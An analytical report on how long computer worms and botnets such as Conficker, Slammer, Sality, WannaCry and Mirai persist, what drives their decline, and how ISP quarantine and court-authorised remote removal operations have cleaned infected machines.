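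The peaks in infections by country clustered around the last weeks of 2010, nearly two years after the Working Group began blocking the domains. The likeliest explanation is that the worm had by then reached most of the machines it could infect. No patch or arrest explains the timing, and countries where the worm had grown faster generally peaked earlier.

After the peak, the median country lost 0.9% of its infections a week, or 37% a year. The slowest lost about 23% a year and the fastest more than half. A high peak didn't imply a slow decline. Belarus declined fastest, although its peak was well above the median.

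### National centres, piracy and old computers

Several governments and industry groups had meanwhile set up national anti-botnet centres. These collect lists of infected addresses, ask internet providers to notify affected customers, and offer help removing the malware. An OECD report from around the time of the decline listed six countries with such centres, including Germany, Japan and Australia.

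Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect. Countries with centres were scattered among the rest, and a test comparing the two groups' rates of decline gave a p-value of 0.54. If the centres made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. With so few countries in one group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it does make a large one unlikely.

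Most infected machines, 74% in Australia and 82% in Germany in 2013, were on the networks of consumer internet providers, which the centres worked with. Infections outside the centres' reach therefore don't explain the result. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said that they had passed the Conficker sinkhole data to providers, which may have ignored it because the botnet was no longer dangerous. In the Netherlands, the consumer providers' share of infections fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, so cleanup went faster on their networks than elsewhere in the country. The two largest Dutch providers had been running their own programmes.

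National conditions were much more clearly related to how many machines caught the worm initially. At the peak, the infected share of broadband subscribers ranged from 0.01% to more than 1% across countries. Some of this variation reflected how many people used Windows XP and Vista, the main vulnerable systems, so the researchers divided each country's infection rate by those systems' market share. Software piracy and an index of how developed a country's information technology was together accounted for 78% of the remaining variation.

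Countries one standard deviation above average in software piracy had about 5.5 times as many infections per XP or Vista user as countries one standard deviation below. Countries with low technical development had 2.2 times as many as countries with high development. Piracy could plausibly cause infections directly, because people with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates for fear that Microsoft will disable their software. But piracy and low technical development are both more common in poorer countries, and a comparison between countries can't fully separate the effects of the three. The paper concludes that these conditions influenced cleanup as well as spread, although its regression covers only peak infection levels.

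Asghari and colleagues compared how quickly Conficker declined in each country with how quickly people replaced their computers or moved to a newer version of Windows. The two were weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.26. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of XP and Vista. The researchers conclude that people with infected machines were less likely than average to upgrade.

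Leaving the machines alone was risky even though Conficker itself was inactive, because a machine with Conficker had missed years of protection and other malware could get in as well. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs. Changing addresses can distort such a comparison, and two computers behind one router can look like a single machine with two infections. When the researchers compared the lists day by day, the overlap was 6%, which is still high for two infections that each affected only a small percentage of subscribers.

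### How many infections are left?

If the number of infected machines, roughly one million in September 2014, had kept falling by 37% a year, about 3,200 would be left at the end of 2026. By the previous section's formula, which ignores new spread, the last infection would disappear after about 31 years, around 2045.

At the slower countries' rate of decline, 23% a year, a million infected machines would still number about 41,000 at the end of 2026, and the last infection would take about 55 years to disappear. If half the million had been in typical countries and half in slow ones, about 22,000 would remain at the end of 2026, nearly all of them in the slow countries. The worldwide decline should therefore slow over time even if no country's rate changes.

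Newer figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Several machines that share a connection can appear as one address, and one machine can use several addresses. In late 2009, estimates ranged from five to thirteen million infected computers behind about six million addresses. At the end of 2014, roughly a million machines appeared at 12 million addresses over six weeks. Other figures count detections, which are recorded each time an antivirus program finds a copy of the worm. The program may have blocked that copy on a healthy machine, and a single infected computer can set off many detections on its neighbours.

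Shadowserver's public dashboard has current counts by country, but it covers only up to two years. For a worldwide figure, Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* gives a Working Group estimate from around 2015. Antivirus companies continued to see the worm after that. Trend Micro still ranked it among the most prevalent malware nine years after its discovery, and *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die* reports a figure from the antivirus firm Bitdefender.

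The best recent series comes from Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, HKCERT, which draws on Shadowserver's data. HKCERT (2019) covers the first quarter of 2019. HKCERT's *Hong Kong Security Watch Report 2024 Q1* (2024) and *香港保安觀察報告2024年第三季* (2024) cover the first and third quarters of 2024.

| Period | Place | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | World | About 7 million | Infected systems, as estimated by Shadowserver | Piscitello |
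| 2014 | World | Nearly 1 million | Infected machines | Asghari and colleagues |
| About 2015 | World | Over 600,000 | Addresses | Graham Cluley |
| About 2020 | World | Up to 150,000 a month | Detections by Bitdefender | *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die* |
| Early 2019 | Hong Kong | 565 | Addresses | HKCERT |
| Early 2024 | Hong Kong | 203 | Addresses, on the busiest day | HKCERT |
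| Third quarter 2024 | Hong Kong | 130 | Addresses, on the busiest day | HKCERT |

The worldwide figures can't show whether the decline has slowed, because each uses a different unit or method. Bitdefender's figure of 150,000 detections a month is compatible with the original decline of 37% a year. At that rate, about 55,000 infected machines would have remained in late 2020, and they could easily have caused that many detections.

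Hong Kong's addresses fell from 565 to 130 in five and a half years, or about 23% a year. At 37% a year, only about 43 would have been left. The 23% rate assumes that HKCERT counted the same way in 2019 and 2024. Counts this small also fluctuate, and this one rose by 13% in the first quarter of 2024 before falling again. Hong Kong wasn't among the 62 countries, so there is no earlier rate to show whether its decline slowed or was always slow.

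One city's rate can't establish the worldwide rate, but it matches that of the slowest countries in the earlier study, where most of the remaining machines should be. A worldwide total in the low tens of thousands at the end of 2026 is therefore a better guess than 3,200, though still uncertain.

### Remnants or reinfection?

Of the three ways to persist, reintroduction fits Conficker worst. Its operators stopped releasing new versions in 2009, and it has no separate population to return from. An infected USB stick in a drawer can restart the worm in a cleaned office, but the copy on the stick comes from the same outbreak.

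New infections clearly sustained the worm in its first two years. If about five million machines were infected in 2009 and 50,000 more caught the worm each day, owners would have had to clean or scrap about as many each day for the total to stay roughly level. The average infection would then have lasted about 100 days. Without new infections, more than 97% of the botnet would have disappeared within a year.

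The decline after 2010 is harder to interpret from counts alone. If infections still lasted 100 days on average, a decline of 37% a year would mean that each infected machine infected 0.87 others before it was cleaned. If the worm had stopped spreading altogether, the same decline would mean that infections lasted a little over two years on average. Both cases produce the same curve, so what Asghari and colleagues call the cleanup rate is only the minimum rate at which owners removed infections. Owners may have been removing them much faster while the worm replaced most of them.

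The researchers concluded from the comparison with Windows XP and Vista that Conficker declined slowly because the infected machines belonged to people who rarely upgraded. That may be right, but new infections among the XP machines still in use would have produced the same slow decline.

Some reinfection did take place. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers caught the worm again soon after cleanup, while others repeatedly ignored the providers' notices. Employees reinfected whole company networks by plugging in old USB sticks, and hospitals had the same trouble with medical equipment. Bitdefender has also detected the worm on Windows 10, which was released years after the worm appeared, although these detections may be only attempted infections.

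Even so, the steadiness of the decline suggests that new infections played a fairly small part. XP and Vista were disappearing throughout this period, which left the worm fewer machines to infect. If it had depended mainly on new infections, its reproduction number should have dropped each year and the decline should have sped up. Instead, the number of infected machines fell at a roughly constant percentage rate in most countries. This isn't proof, because the remaining machines may have taken longer to clean once owners had dealt with the easier cases, which could have hidden a fall in the spread. Reinfection within a company also depends more on that company's machines than on the country's.

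The version C infections offer a rough check. The Rendon Group's table of variants lists ways for C to update itself but none for it to infect clean machines, although Piscitello's table does list some. The number of addresses infected with C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 by early December, while the number infected with A and B levelled off in the millions. If the Rendon Group is right about C, this is the difference we would expect between a remnant and a version that was still spreading, and C's decline shows that a remnant can shrink much faster than 37% a year while many of its machines still have attentive owners.

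By 2014 Conficker was probably mostly a remnant of the 2009 and 2010 outbreak, prolonged by pockets of reinfection inside companies and through USB sticks. It may have been endemic in a few badly run networks, but there is little sign that it was endemic in the world's computers as a whole. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining infected machines could be forgotten embedded systems, which are computers built into other equipment. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the campaign's documents, now advises network managers to treat a Conficker infection as a sign that they are still running very old machines.

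## What became of other worms and botnets after they were stopped?

Once nobody was running Conficker, its infections fell by more than a third a year. Other old malware has declined at similar rates, and at least one worm, SQL Slammer, has practically disappeared. Malware that people still maintain is much harder to get rid of. Criminals have rebuilt botnets within months of a police takedown, and people keep building new botnets from source code published ten years ago.

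### Slammer and Sality

On 25 January 2003, Slammer took minutes to infect about 75,000 machines running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. These were nearly all the vulnerable machines on the internet, although Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet. In APNIC's *Slammer* (2023), the network researcher John Kristoff recalls that a handful of infected machines saturated his university's internet connection.

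Slammer was so disruptive that network operators blocked port 1434, the numbered channel it used, and owners took infected machines offline. The worm existed only in a machine's memory, so a restart removed it, although an unpatched machine could be infected again.

Even so, it took years to fade. *Take Back Wednesday?* (Ullrich, 2016) reported that 20,000 to 30,000 addresses a day were scanning for vulnerable machines in 2003 and 2004, but only about 50 in November 2016. That is a decline of 36 to 39% a year, close to Conficker's 37%. The match may be partly luck, because Ullrich didn't know whether the last 50 were infected or belonged to research projects. At that rate, about three would have been left by early 2023. Kristoff monitored about 300 systems for several weeks around then and received no copies.

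Kristoff's test was quite sensitive. An infected machine with a slow connection of one megabit per second sends about 300 copies a second to random addresses. There are about 4.3 billion addresses, so one of his 300 systems should receive a copy from that machine about every 13 hours. He could still have missed some infected machines, because a flaw in how Slammer chose addresses could have made a particular machine skip all of his systems, and filters could have hidden others. Still, his conclusion that "for all practical purposes the worm is dead" seems right.

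The security firm Check Point reported a "massive surge" in Slammer attempts in late 2016, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). By the same arithmetic, a few machines could have produced it, so the surge need not mean that more machines were infected.

Sality, which also dates from 2003, lasted much longer. It attaches itself to program files and spreads with them on USB sticks, in shared folders and through file sharing. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), this kept infections regenerating without any effort from the operator. Infected machines passed commands directly to one another, so police had no central server to seize.

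The security firm CrowdStrike and police from several countries finally cut off Sality's operator on 31 August 2026. Each infected machine kept a list of others and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. Any machine that answered correctly could join the network, so the defenders added their own servers to the lists and removed the real members. The operator couldn't easily fix this weakness, because a new version of Sality would have competed with the old one for the same files and split the botnet.

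More than 15,000 machines were still receiving programs from Sality's operator at the end. According to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), Europol, the EU's police agency, put the peak at up to one million machines. But Kleissner (2015), in *Sality*, estimated about four million infections in December 2015. By Kleissner's figure, Sality then lost about 40% of its machines a year; by Europol's, it lost at most about a third. Both rates are rough because the counts may not cover the same kinds of machine. Either way, Sality was shrinking while its operator was still active, so new infections weren't replacing the ones that owners removed.

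The operator had little reason to give up, because the botnet cost almost nothing to run. CrowdStrike estimates that one program, which redirected victims' cryptocurrency payments, brought in at least $150,000.

The operation did not remove Sality from the infected machines. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, Shadowserver is working with internet providers to find and notify the machines' owners. The defenders are now in roughly the same position as the Conficker Working Group in 2009, but with far fewer machines to clean.

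### How WannaCry kept spreading after its kill switch

WannaCry is a ransomware worm that encrypts victims' files and demands money to restore them. In May 2017 it reached more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

Each new copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name and shut itself down if the domain answered. At first nobody owned the domain, so the copies carried on. Two British researchers then registered it, and the attack stopped after about seven hours, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). The worm's creators probably hadn't intended the check as a kill switch. Some test environments answer requests for any domain, so an answer from an unregistered one would have been a sign that researchers were examining the worm.

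The antivirus company Sophos blocked 5.1 million WannaCry infection attempts in the last three months of 2018, and 4.3 million in August 2019 alone. Mackenzie cautions in *WannaCry Aftershock* that these totals also depend on how many customers report to the company. The 2018 attempts involved 12,481 different versions of the worm, and the original accounted for only 40 of those attempts.

The Sophos team obtained 2,725 of the versions, which together made up 98% of the attempts. All of them had a disabled kill switch and a corrupt archive where the encryption program should have been, so they could spread but couldn't encrypt anything. The most common version already existed two days after the outbreak began. Someone had probably disabled its kill switch by editing the finished program by hand, since the changes don't look like the original programmers' work.

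The kill switch therefore stopped the original but left unpatched machines open to versions without it. Losing the ability to encrypt probably helped these versions last, because owners notice encrypted files almost immediately but can miss an infection that encrypts nothing for years. In the SIS model, slower detection means a lower removal rate and a higher R0. The harmless versions also gave some protection against the original, which skipped machines that already had a copy.

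Patching doesn't clean a machine either. A computer that caught WannaCry before its owner installed the patch can go on attacking others.

The kill switch may still be containing the original WannaCry. Jamie Hankins, one of the researchers who registered the domain, said that it prevented about 60 million attacks in June 2019. That figure is probably too high, because it may include requests from the many altered versions that still contact the domain but ignore its answer. But Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* (2019) warns that if the domains lapsed, harmful copies could start spreading again.

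WannaCry was still around in 2026. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q3 2025. Mobile statistics* (2025) implies that about 6,000 Kaspersky customers encountered the worm in that quarter. The number was about 5,100 in Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026). These figures count blocked attacks, not infected machines. The fairly level count suggests that WannaCry is still spreading, but old infections that were never cleaned up could also produce it.

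### Botnets whose operators came back

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold access to infected machines to other criminals. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over about 700 of its servers. Infected machines accepted updates from those servers, so the police sent them an update that deleted Emotet in April. The police could not have done this with Conficker, because it checked updates for a valid signature.

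The police had removed Emotet's control system and most of its infections, but it returned in November, when machines infected with another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it. The police had not reached those machines or the criminals who wanted to use Emotet, and they had not reached everyone who had its code.

Qakbot, which criminals also used to get ransomware into companies, came back even faster. The FBI redirected infected machines to its own servers, which had them download a removal program. It found more than 700,000 infected machines and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but announced no arrests when it made the operation public on 29 August 2023. Shadowserver then gave defenders a list of past Qakbot infections, which was useful because the FBI's program did not remove other malware that had come in through Qakbot. By December, Microsoft was seeing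 a new version in emails to hotels and similar businesses.

Both cases look more like reintroduction than ongoing spread. The operators were the reservoir, since they could release the malware again even if no infected machines remained. But the takedowns probably had some lasting benefit, because the operators had to rebuild their networks of infected machines almost from scratch. Microsoft described the December Qakbot campaign as small.

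Operators who still have enough infected machines may not need to rebuild their botnet. ZeroAccess, which generated fake clicks on advertisements, started up again in January 2015 after six months of inactivity. Dell SecureWorks counted 55,208 IP addresses taking part over nine days. It can therefore be worth cleaning up a botnet even while it is idle.

### Mirai and its descendants

Mirai infects routers, cameras and video recorders by trying about 60 common usernames and passwords, many of them factory defaults. Its operators used the devices for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. In September 2016 one of its authors published the source code. The three authors pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017, but by then anyone could use the code to build a botnet.

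Two months after Mirai's code came out, Ullrich suggested checking in 13 years how many video recorders would still be sending Mirai-style scans. Ten years later, Kaspersky reports that Mirai variants still dominate the malware sent to its decoy devices.

One of the largest descendants, Aisuru, emerged in late 2024. Cloudflare (2025), a company that protects websites from such attacks, estimated that Aisuru had infected one to four million devices by the third quarter of 2025. In October 2025 its operators used it to start Kimwolf, a variant that could also reach devices behind a home router. In January 2026 the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness Kimwolf was using, which slowed it somewhat. But the journalist Brian Krebs reports that other botnets then copied Kimwolf's methods and competed for the same devices (Krebs on Security, 2026).

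In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities took down the control systems of four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. Canadian and German police also took action against suspected operators.

It isn't clear how much the takedown reduced attacks. Figures from Cloudflare (2026) imply that attacks above one terabit per second rose from 130 in the first quarter of 2026 to 805 in the second, immediately afterwards. They fell to 251 in the third quarter, which Cloudflare suggests may reflect the police action. The delay makes that explanation doubtful. Attackers had also been moving to methods that trick other people's servers into sending the traffic, so the number of large attacks is a poor guide to the number of infected devices.

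New botnets have appeared in the meantime. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described one of Mirai's latest descendants in August. Another device botnet, FlyLegit, had about 2,015 active devices in mainland China in early September. *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports that it spreads through weak passwords and known flaws, including a router flaw from 2018. It also shuts down competing programs on the devices it infects. If such competition is common, taking down one botnet may leave more devices for the others.

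Like Slammer, the original Mirai lives only in memory, so a restart removes it. But the device can catch it again if the owner hasn't changed the password. Mirai also has a supply of new hosts, which Slammer lacked once Microsoft had fixed SQL Server. Every insecure camera or router that someone connects corresponds to a birth in the SIR model. A router with an eight-year-old flaw is also still a host if nobody replaces it.

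BADBOX 2.0 is a botnet made up largely of cheap Android devices such as TV boxes, many of which were sold with malware already installed. Google sued its operators in July 2025 and said the botnet included more than ten million devices. According to Krebs on Security, the criminals behind Kimwolf shared a screenshot in January 2026 indicating that they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel. A similar botnet, Popa, has used millions of TV boxes over four years to relay other people's internet traffic.

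A botnet of pre-infected boxes doesn't have to spread. If shops sell 100,000 infected boxes a month and people keep each one for three years, the number in use settles at 3.6 million. Seizing the control servers doesn't change how many boxes are sold or how long people keep them. In May 2026, Dutch police acted against 200 servers that controlled at least 17 million infected computers, tablets and phones, according to the Dutch cybersecurity agency NCSC (2026). Taking the servers offline stopped the operators from using the devices but didn't clean them. Permanently shrinking a botnet of pre-infected boxes requires stopping their sale or getting owners to replace them sooner.

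### Worms written to stop

A few worms had a built-in end date. Code Red infected about 359,000 web servers in less than 14 hours in July 2001. It spread from the 1st to the 19th of the month, attacked the White House website's address from the 20th to the 27th, and then went dormant. But some infected machines had the wrong date, so their copies were still spreading when the next month began, and the worm began spreading widely again on 1 August.

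Code Red II, a different worm that used the same flaw, appeared that August. Its code made it stop at the beginning of October. But in March 2003 a new version appeared in which somebody had changed the date check so that it had practically no end date.

Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install the Microsoft patch for the flaw that both had used. Where the patch was installed, neither worm could infect the machine again through that flaw. Welchia also deleted itself if it ran in 2004 or later. But its search for new machines to infect overloaded many networks.

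An end date can eliminate most copies at once, which ordinary cleanup rarely does. But it has to work on practically every copy. If a machine's clock is wrong or someone edits the code, a single copy that keeps running past the date can restart the outbreak, provided enough vulnerable machines remain. WannaCry's kill switch failed in much the same way, as some copies kept spreading despite it.

### Has any malware been eradicated?

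Of the cases here, Slammer is probably the most likely to have died out. Judging by Kristoff's test, it is very unlikely to still be spreading on the open internet, though the test can't rule out copies surviving on private networks.

Researchers still have samples of Slammer, and anyone with a copy could release it again. Whether it could spread depends on how many unpatched copies of SQL Server from around 2000 are still online. If too few remain for R to exceed 1, a new release would soon die out. Old malware can therefore stop being a threat even while samples survive, if the machines it could infect are gone. Twenty years later, some networks still block port 1434, which Slammer used, perhaps only because nobody has removed the filters.

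The cases in this section over-represent malware that lasted, so we can't use them to estimate what share of malware persists. Researchers write about Conficker and Sality partly because they lasted, while a botnet that disappears after a takedown leaves little to study. Halstead and Righetti note that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of systems. Few of these have counts covering the following decade. The virus records that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed are a better guide for the late 1990s, because they also cover short-lived viruses.

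There is also a bias the other way, because a quiet file infector could survive on a few hundred offline machines without anyone noticing. A lack of recent reports is therefore much weaker evidence that it has gone than it is for Slammer, whose constant scanning would have revealed almost any survivor on the open internet.

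## What removes infections from machines whose owners do nothing?

An infected security camera usually still works as a camera while it helps flood someone else's website with traffic. The attack harms the website's owner, and the camera's owner has no reason to suspect anything. Owners who do find out often can't fix the problem. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues point out in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019) that an internet provider usually can't tell customers which of their devices is infected, and that no tools exist for removing infections from household devices.

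Internet providers are better placed to act. Çetin and colleagues monitored about 300,000 unused internet addresses, where any traffic is suspicious, and traced the Mirai scans that arrived there. Nearly 88% of the infected addresses belonged to consumer broadband networks, whose providers can contact their customers. But a provider that cleans up its network has to pay for staff and may lose annoyed customers, while most of the benefit goes to websites elsewhere. Providers should have a stronger incentive when the infected device is their own router, and Noroozian reports in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that it often is.

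### Updates, removal tools and new hardware

Automatic updates require the least from owners. Windows regularly checks Microsoft's servers for patches and installs them. Microsoft also sends out a tool each month that finds and deletes common malware, which patches can't do. Microsoft released an extra edition in April 2011, when the FBI acted against the Coreflood botnet, according to CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI*.

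A machine with updates switched off, like many of those with Conficker, gets neither the patch nor the tool. Antivirus programs miss a similar group. According to Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup*, more than 85% of the computers with Retadup, a worm that French police removed in 2019, had no third-party antivirus program. Avast sells such programs and gives no figure for healthy computers, so we can't judge from this number how well they protect people. But it suggests that a better antivirus program would have reached few of the infected machines.

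Owners eventually scrap every machine, infected or not. If they keep routers for six years on average, and are equally likely to scrap one in any year, scrapping removes about 15% of the remaining infections each year, and about half are left after four years. Infected machines may stay in use longer than average, and Asghari and colleagues concluded that those infected with Conficker did.

For some devices, replacement is the only lasting fix. In an operation announced in 2024, the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of Cisco and Netgear routers, as SecurityWeek reported. Most were so old that their makers had stopped issuing security updates, so they remained vulnerable after the cleanup. A new device isn't necessarily safer, though, because manufacturers still sell poorly secured ones.

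### Cutting off infected customers

Çetin and colleagues worked with a European internet provider to test whether it could get its customers to remove infections. The provider had several million customers and received a daily list of infected addresses from Shadowserver. It put infected customers in a quarantine where they could reach only 41 sites, including antivirus companies, webmail, online banks and a forum for elderly people. When they tried to open any other page, they saw a notice about Mirai with instructions to change their devices' passwords, restart the devices and reset the router. They could restore their connection by filling in a form about the steps they had taken.

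Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email with the same advice, or no notice for 14 days. They counted a customer as clean only if the infection disappeared within those 14 days and didn't reappear in the next three weeks. They also tracked customers outside the experiment, including two groups that never received notices.

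| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment: quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Experiment: email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Experiment: no notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Earlier quarantine, with a less clear notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Provider's cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

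Quarantine removed about 70% of the infections that would otherwise have lasted beyond two weeks. The groups were small, so the true gap between quarantine and no notice could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 33 percentage points. Email had no detectable effect. The researchers interviewed 16 of the emailed customers, and only half remembered receiving the message.

Quarantine worked even on customers who misunderstood the problem. About a third of quarantined customers said they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which does not clean an infected camera. But around 40% said they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who only got an email.

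The cleanup rate without any notice is high partly because a restart removes Mirai. Business customers probably leave their devices on for longer, which would explain their lower rate.

Restarts can't explain why the infections stayed away, however. The researchers infected seven vulnerable devices in the laboratory, restarted them and put them back online. Six caught Mirai again, on average within 2 to 47 minutes. Yet only five of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group were reinfected in the next five months. Some may have left the device unplugged, or closed the route into it by resetting their router. But most infections among customers who got no notice didn't return during the three-week check either, and the researchers found no satisfactory explanation.

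The national anti-botnet centres had no visible effect on Conficker, whereas quarantine worked against Mirai. One reason is that Conficker survives a restart and Mirai doesn't, so far fewer Conficker infections would have disappeared by accident. But quarantine also cleared Mirai better than no notice did, so restarts can't be the whole explanation. The centres mostly passed on information, which providers could ignore and customers could overlook, and even against Mirai an email achieved nothing. Unlike the Mirai study, Asghari and colleagues also compared whole countries, where one provider's success could easily disappear in the average.

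Quarantine is expensive for the provider. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who got an email. Of the 137 customers quarantined in the two studies, 22 complained that they couldn't work and six threatened to cancel their contracts. Çetin and colleagues therefore suggest that governments may have to make providers legally responsible for dealing with infections. Even then, providers can only quarantine customers they know are infected. On a typical day, Shadowserver's list included only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers could see.

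### Using the malware's own commands

Defenders who take over a botnet's control server can sometimes use it to stop or delete the malware. Police did this with Emotet in 2021, but its operators later rebuilt the botnet.

American authorities had used this method ten years earlier against Coreflood, which stole banking passwords from hundreds of thousands of computers. In April 2011 a federal court let them seize 29 domain names and redirect infected machines to a substitute server, as Krebs on Security (2011) reported. The server sent each copy of Coreflood a command to quit. According to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011), many newer botnets would have rejected the command without proof that it came from their operators, but Coreflood was too old to have that protection.

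eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently* explained that Coreflood stayed on the computer and needed a new stop command after every restart. The authorities had chosen not to uninstall it, an approach that Barry Greene, whose nonprofit ran the substitute server, described as "baby steps" in Krebs on Security.

Stopping Coreflood still helped with cleanup. A copy that wasn't running couldn't update itself to evade antivirus programs, which then began to detect it. The FBI also notified victims with the help of internet providers. One victim, a hospital network, found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. The botnet soon shrank by nearly 90% in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*. That figure may overstate the cleanup, because it seems to be based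 on signals from infected computers, and a copy that has quit sends none until the computer restarts.

The FBI later sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 victims, all of whom had agreed in writing. In June 2011 it told the court that the decline had levelled off and that it no longer needed the substitute server. Once that server was switched off, Coreflood would start running again on the remaining machines, but its operators couldn't reach them without the seized domains.

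In 2019, French police removed a worm called Retadup from many more machines. Retadup spread through disguised shortcuts on USB sticks and other drives, mostly in Latin America, and used infected computers to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers at Avast found that a particular response from the control server would make a copy destroy itself, without running any new code on the victim's machine. Most of the control servers were in France, so Avast took the idea to the French Gendarmerie in March, and a prosecutor approved it in July.

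The investigators had to work in secret. If the operators had learned of the plan, they could have used their last days of control to install ransomware on hundreds of thousands of computers. When the police put their own server in place, several thousand machines contacted it in the first second.

Avast eventually counted more than 850,000 removals. Retadup identified each machine partly by its hard disk's serial number, so this figure is probably much closer to the number of machines than the address counts for other botnets are. Disguised shortcuts left on other drives could still have reinfected a computer, but the police server should have sent the new copy the same response for as long as the server was running.

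### PlugX and its USB sticks

PlugX is a spying program that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have used since at least 2014. A version from 2020 copies itself onto USB sticks, so it can reach computers with no internet connection. By September 2023 one of its control servers had gone offline, and anyone could take over the server's internet address. Aimé and Meslay did so for $7, as they describe in *Unplugging PlugX* (2024).

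Over six months, the two researchers, who work for the French security firm Sekoia, received connections from more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries. The number of infected machines was probably far smaller. On a typical day, the researchers saw 90,000 to 100,000 addresses.

Aimé and Meslay found two ways to remove the PlugX worm. The first used the worm's built-in command to delete itself, which a single response from the server could trigger on any infected computer. But this left infected USB sticks untouched, so the worm could come back. The second sent a small program that also cleaned any stick plugged in at the time. This meant deleting files and moving folders on the stick, which they called "very intrusive".

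Sekoia let national authorities decide whether to remove the worm and built a website where they could choose which networks to clean. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 were interested in removal, and 10 went ahead. Most removals used the simpler method. The server sent 59,475 removal responses to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address. Some addresses may have received several responses because multiple computers shared a connection or because infected USB sticks brought the worm back.

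The FBI ran the American part of the operation with French police from August 2024 to 3 January 2025. The server obtained each machine's internet address, then sent the deletion command only to machines in the United States. This removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. It isn't clear whether the international figure includes these machines, but even if it doesn't, the two totals add up to only about a tenth of the addresses that Sekoia had seen on a typical day.

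The command can't reach a computer that is switched off or offline, or an infected USB stick that isn't plugged in. Such a stick could reinfect an American computer now that the FBI's operation has ended. The command also couldn't reach copies that contacted only the worm's three other known control servers. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the worm's way of spreading made it "nearly unstoppable".

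### Changing a machine without its owner's consent

The legal basis for remote removal in the United States has changed since Coreflood. In 2011 the authorities brought a civil case against the unknown operators and asked victims for consent before uninstalling the malware. For PlugX, they used criminal procedure Rule 41(b)(6)(B), which lets one judge authorise remote searches when hackers have damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. The FBI had used the same rule in 2021 to remove hackers' tools from private email servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2021).

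The rule allows investigators to search computers and to "seize or copy" information. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* treats PlugX itself as the thing to seize, so deleting the malware counts as seizing it. The FBI told owners only afterwards, through their internet providers. It argued that earlier publicity would have given the hackers a chance to change the malware.

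A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) objected that the government shouldn't alter a private computer without permission except in an emergency, and that malware which had been active for years hardly counted as one. Another reader replied that cutting off the customer's connection instead would disable every device in the house and leave the PC infected. Deleting malware remotely is also risky because a faulty command could damage thousands of machines at once.

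The case for removal seems stronger for PlugX's built-in command. Most owners didn't know about the infection, so waiting for their consent would usually have meant leaving it in place. A criminal could have taken over the same address for $7 and gained access to the same computers. The FBI also tested the command beforehand and found that it affected no legitimate files. The objection is stronger against the method that also cleaned USB sticks, because that method changed the owner's folders and could delete files that PlugX had copied there.

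Russian military intelligence hijacked thousands of TP-Link home and office routers to steal passwords. In April 2026 the FBI announced that, with a court's permission, it had sent the American routers commands that restored their settings and blocked the hackers' original way in. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reported that the owners didn't know in advance. They could undo the changes by resetting the router, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*. That makes the FBI's intrusion easier to defend, though a reset could also let the hackers back in.

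*Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a smaller operation in November 2026 removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers. The year's largest operations, such as the Dutch one in May, cut off the operators but left the devices infected.

### What made removal work

None of the successful removals required owners to understand the infection. For quarantined customers, unplugging the right device was enough, and Retadup's victims didn't have to do anything.

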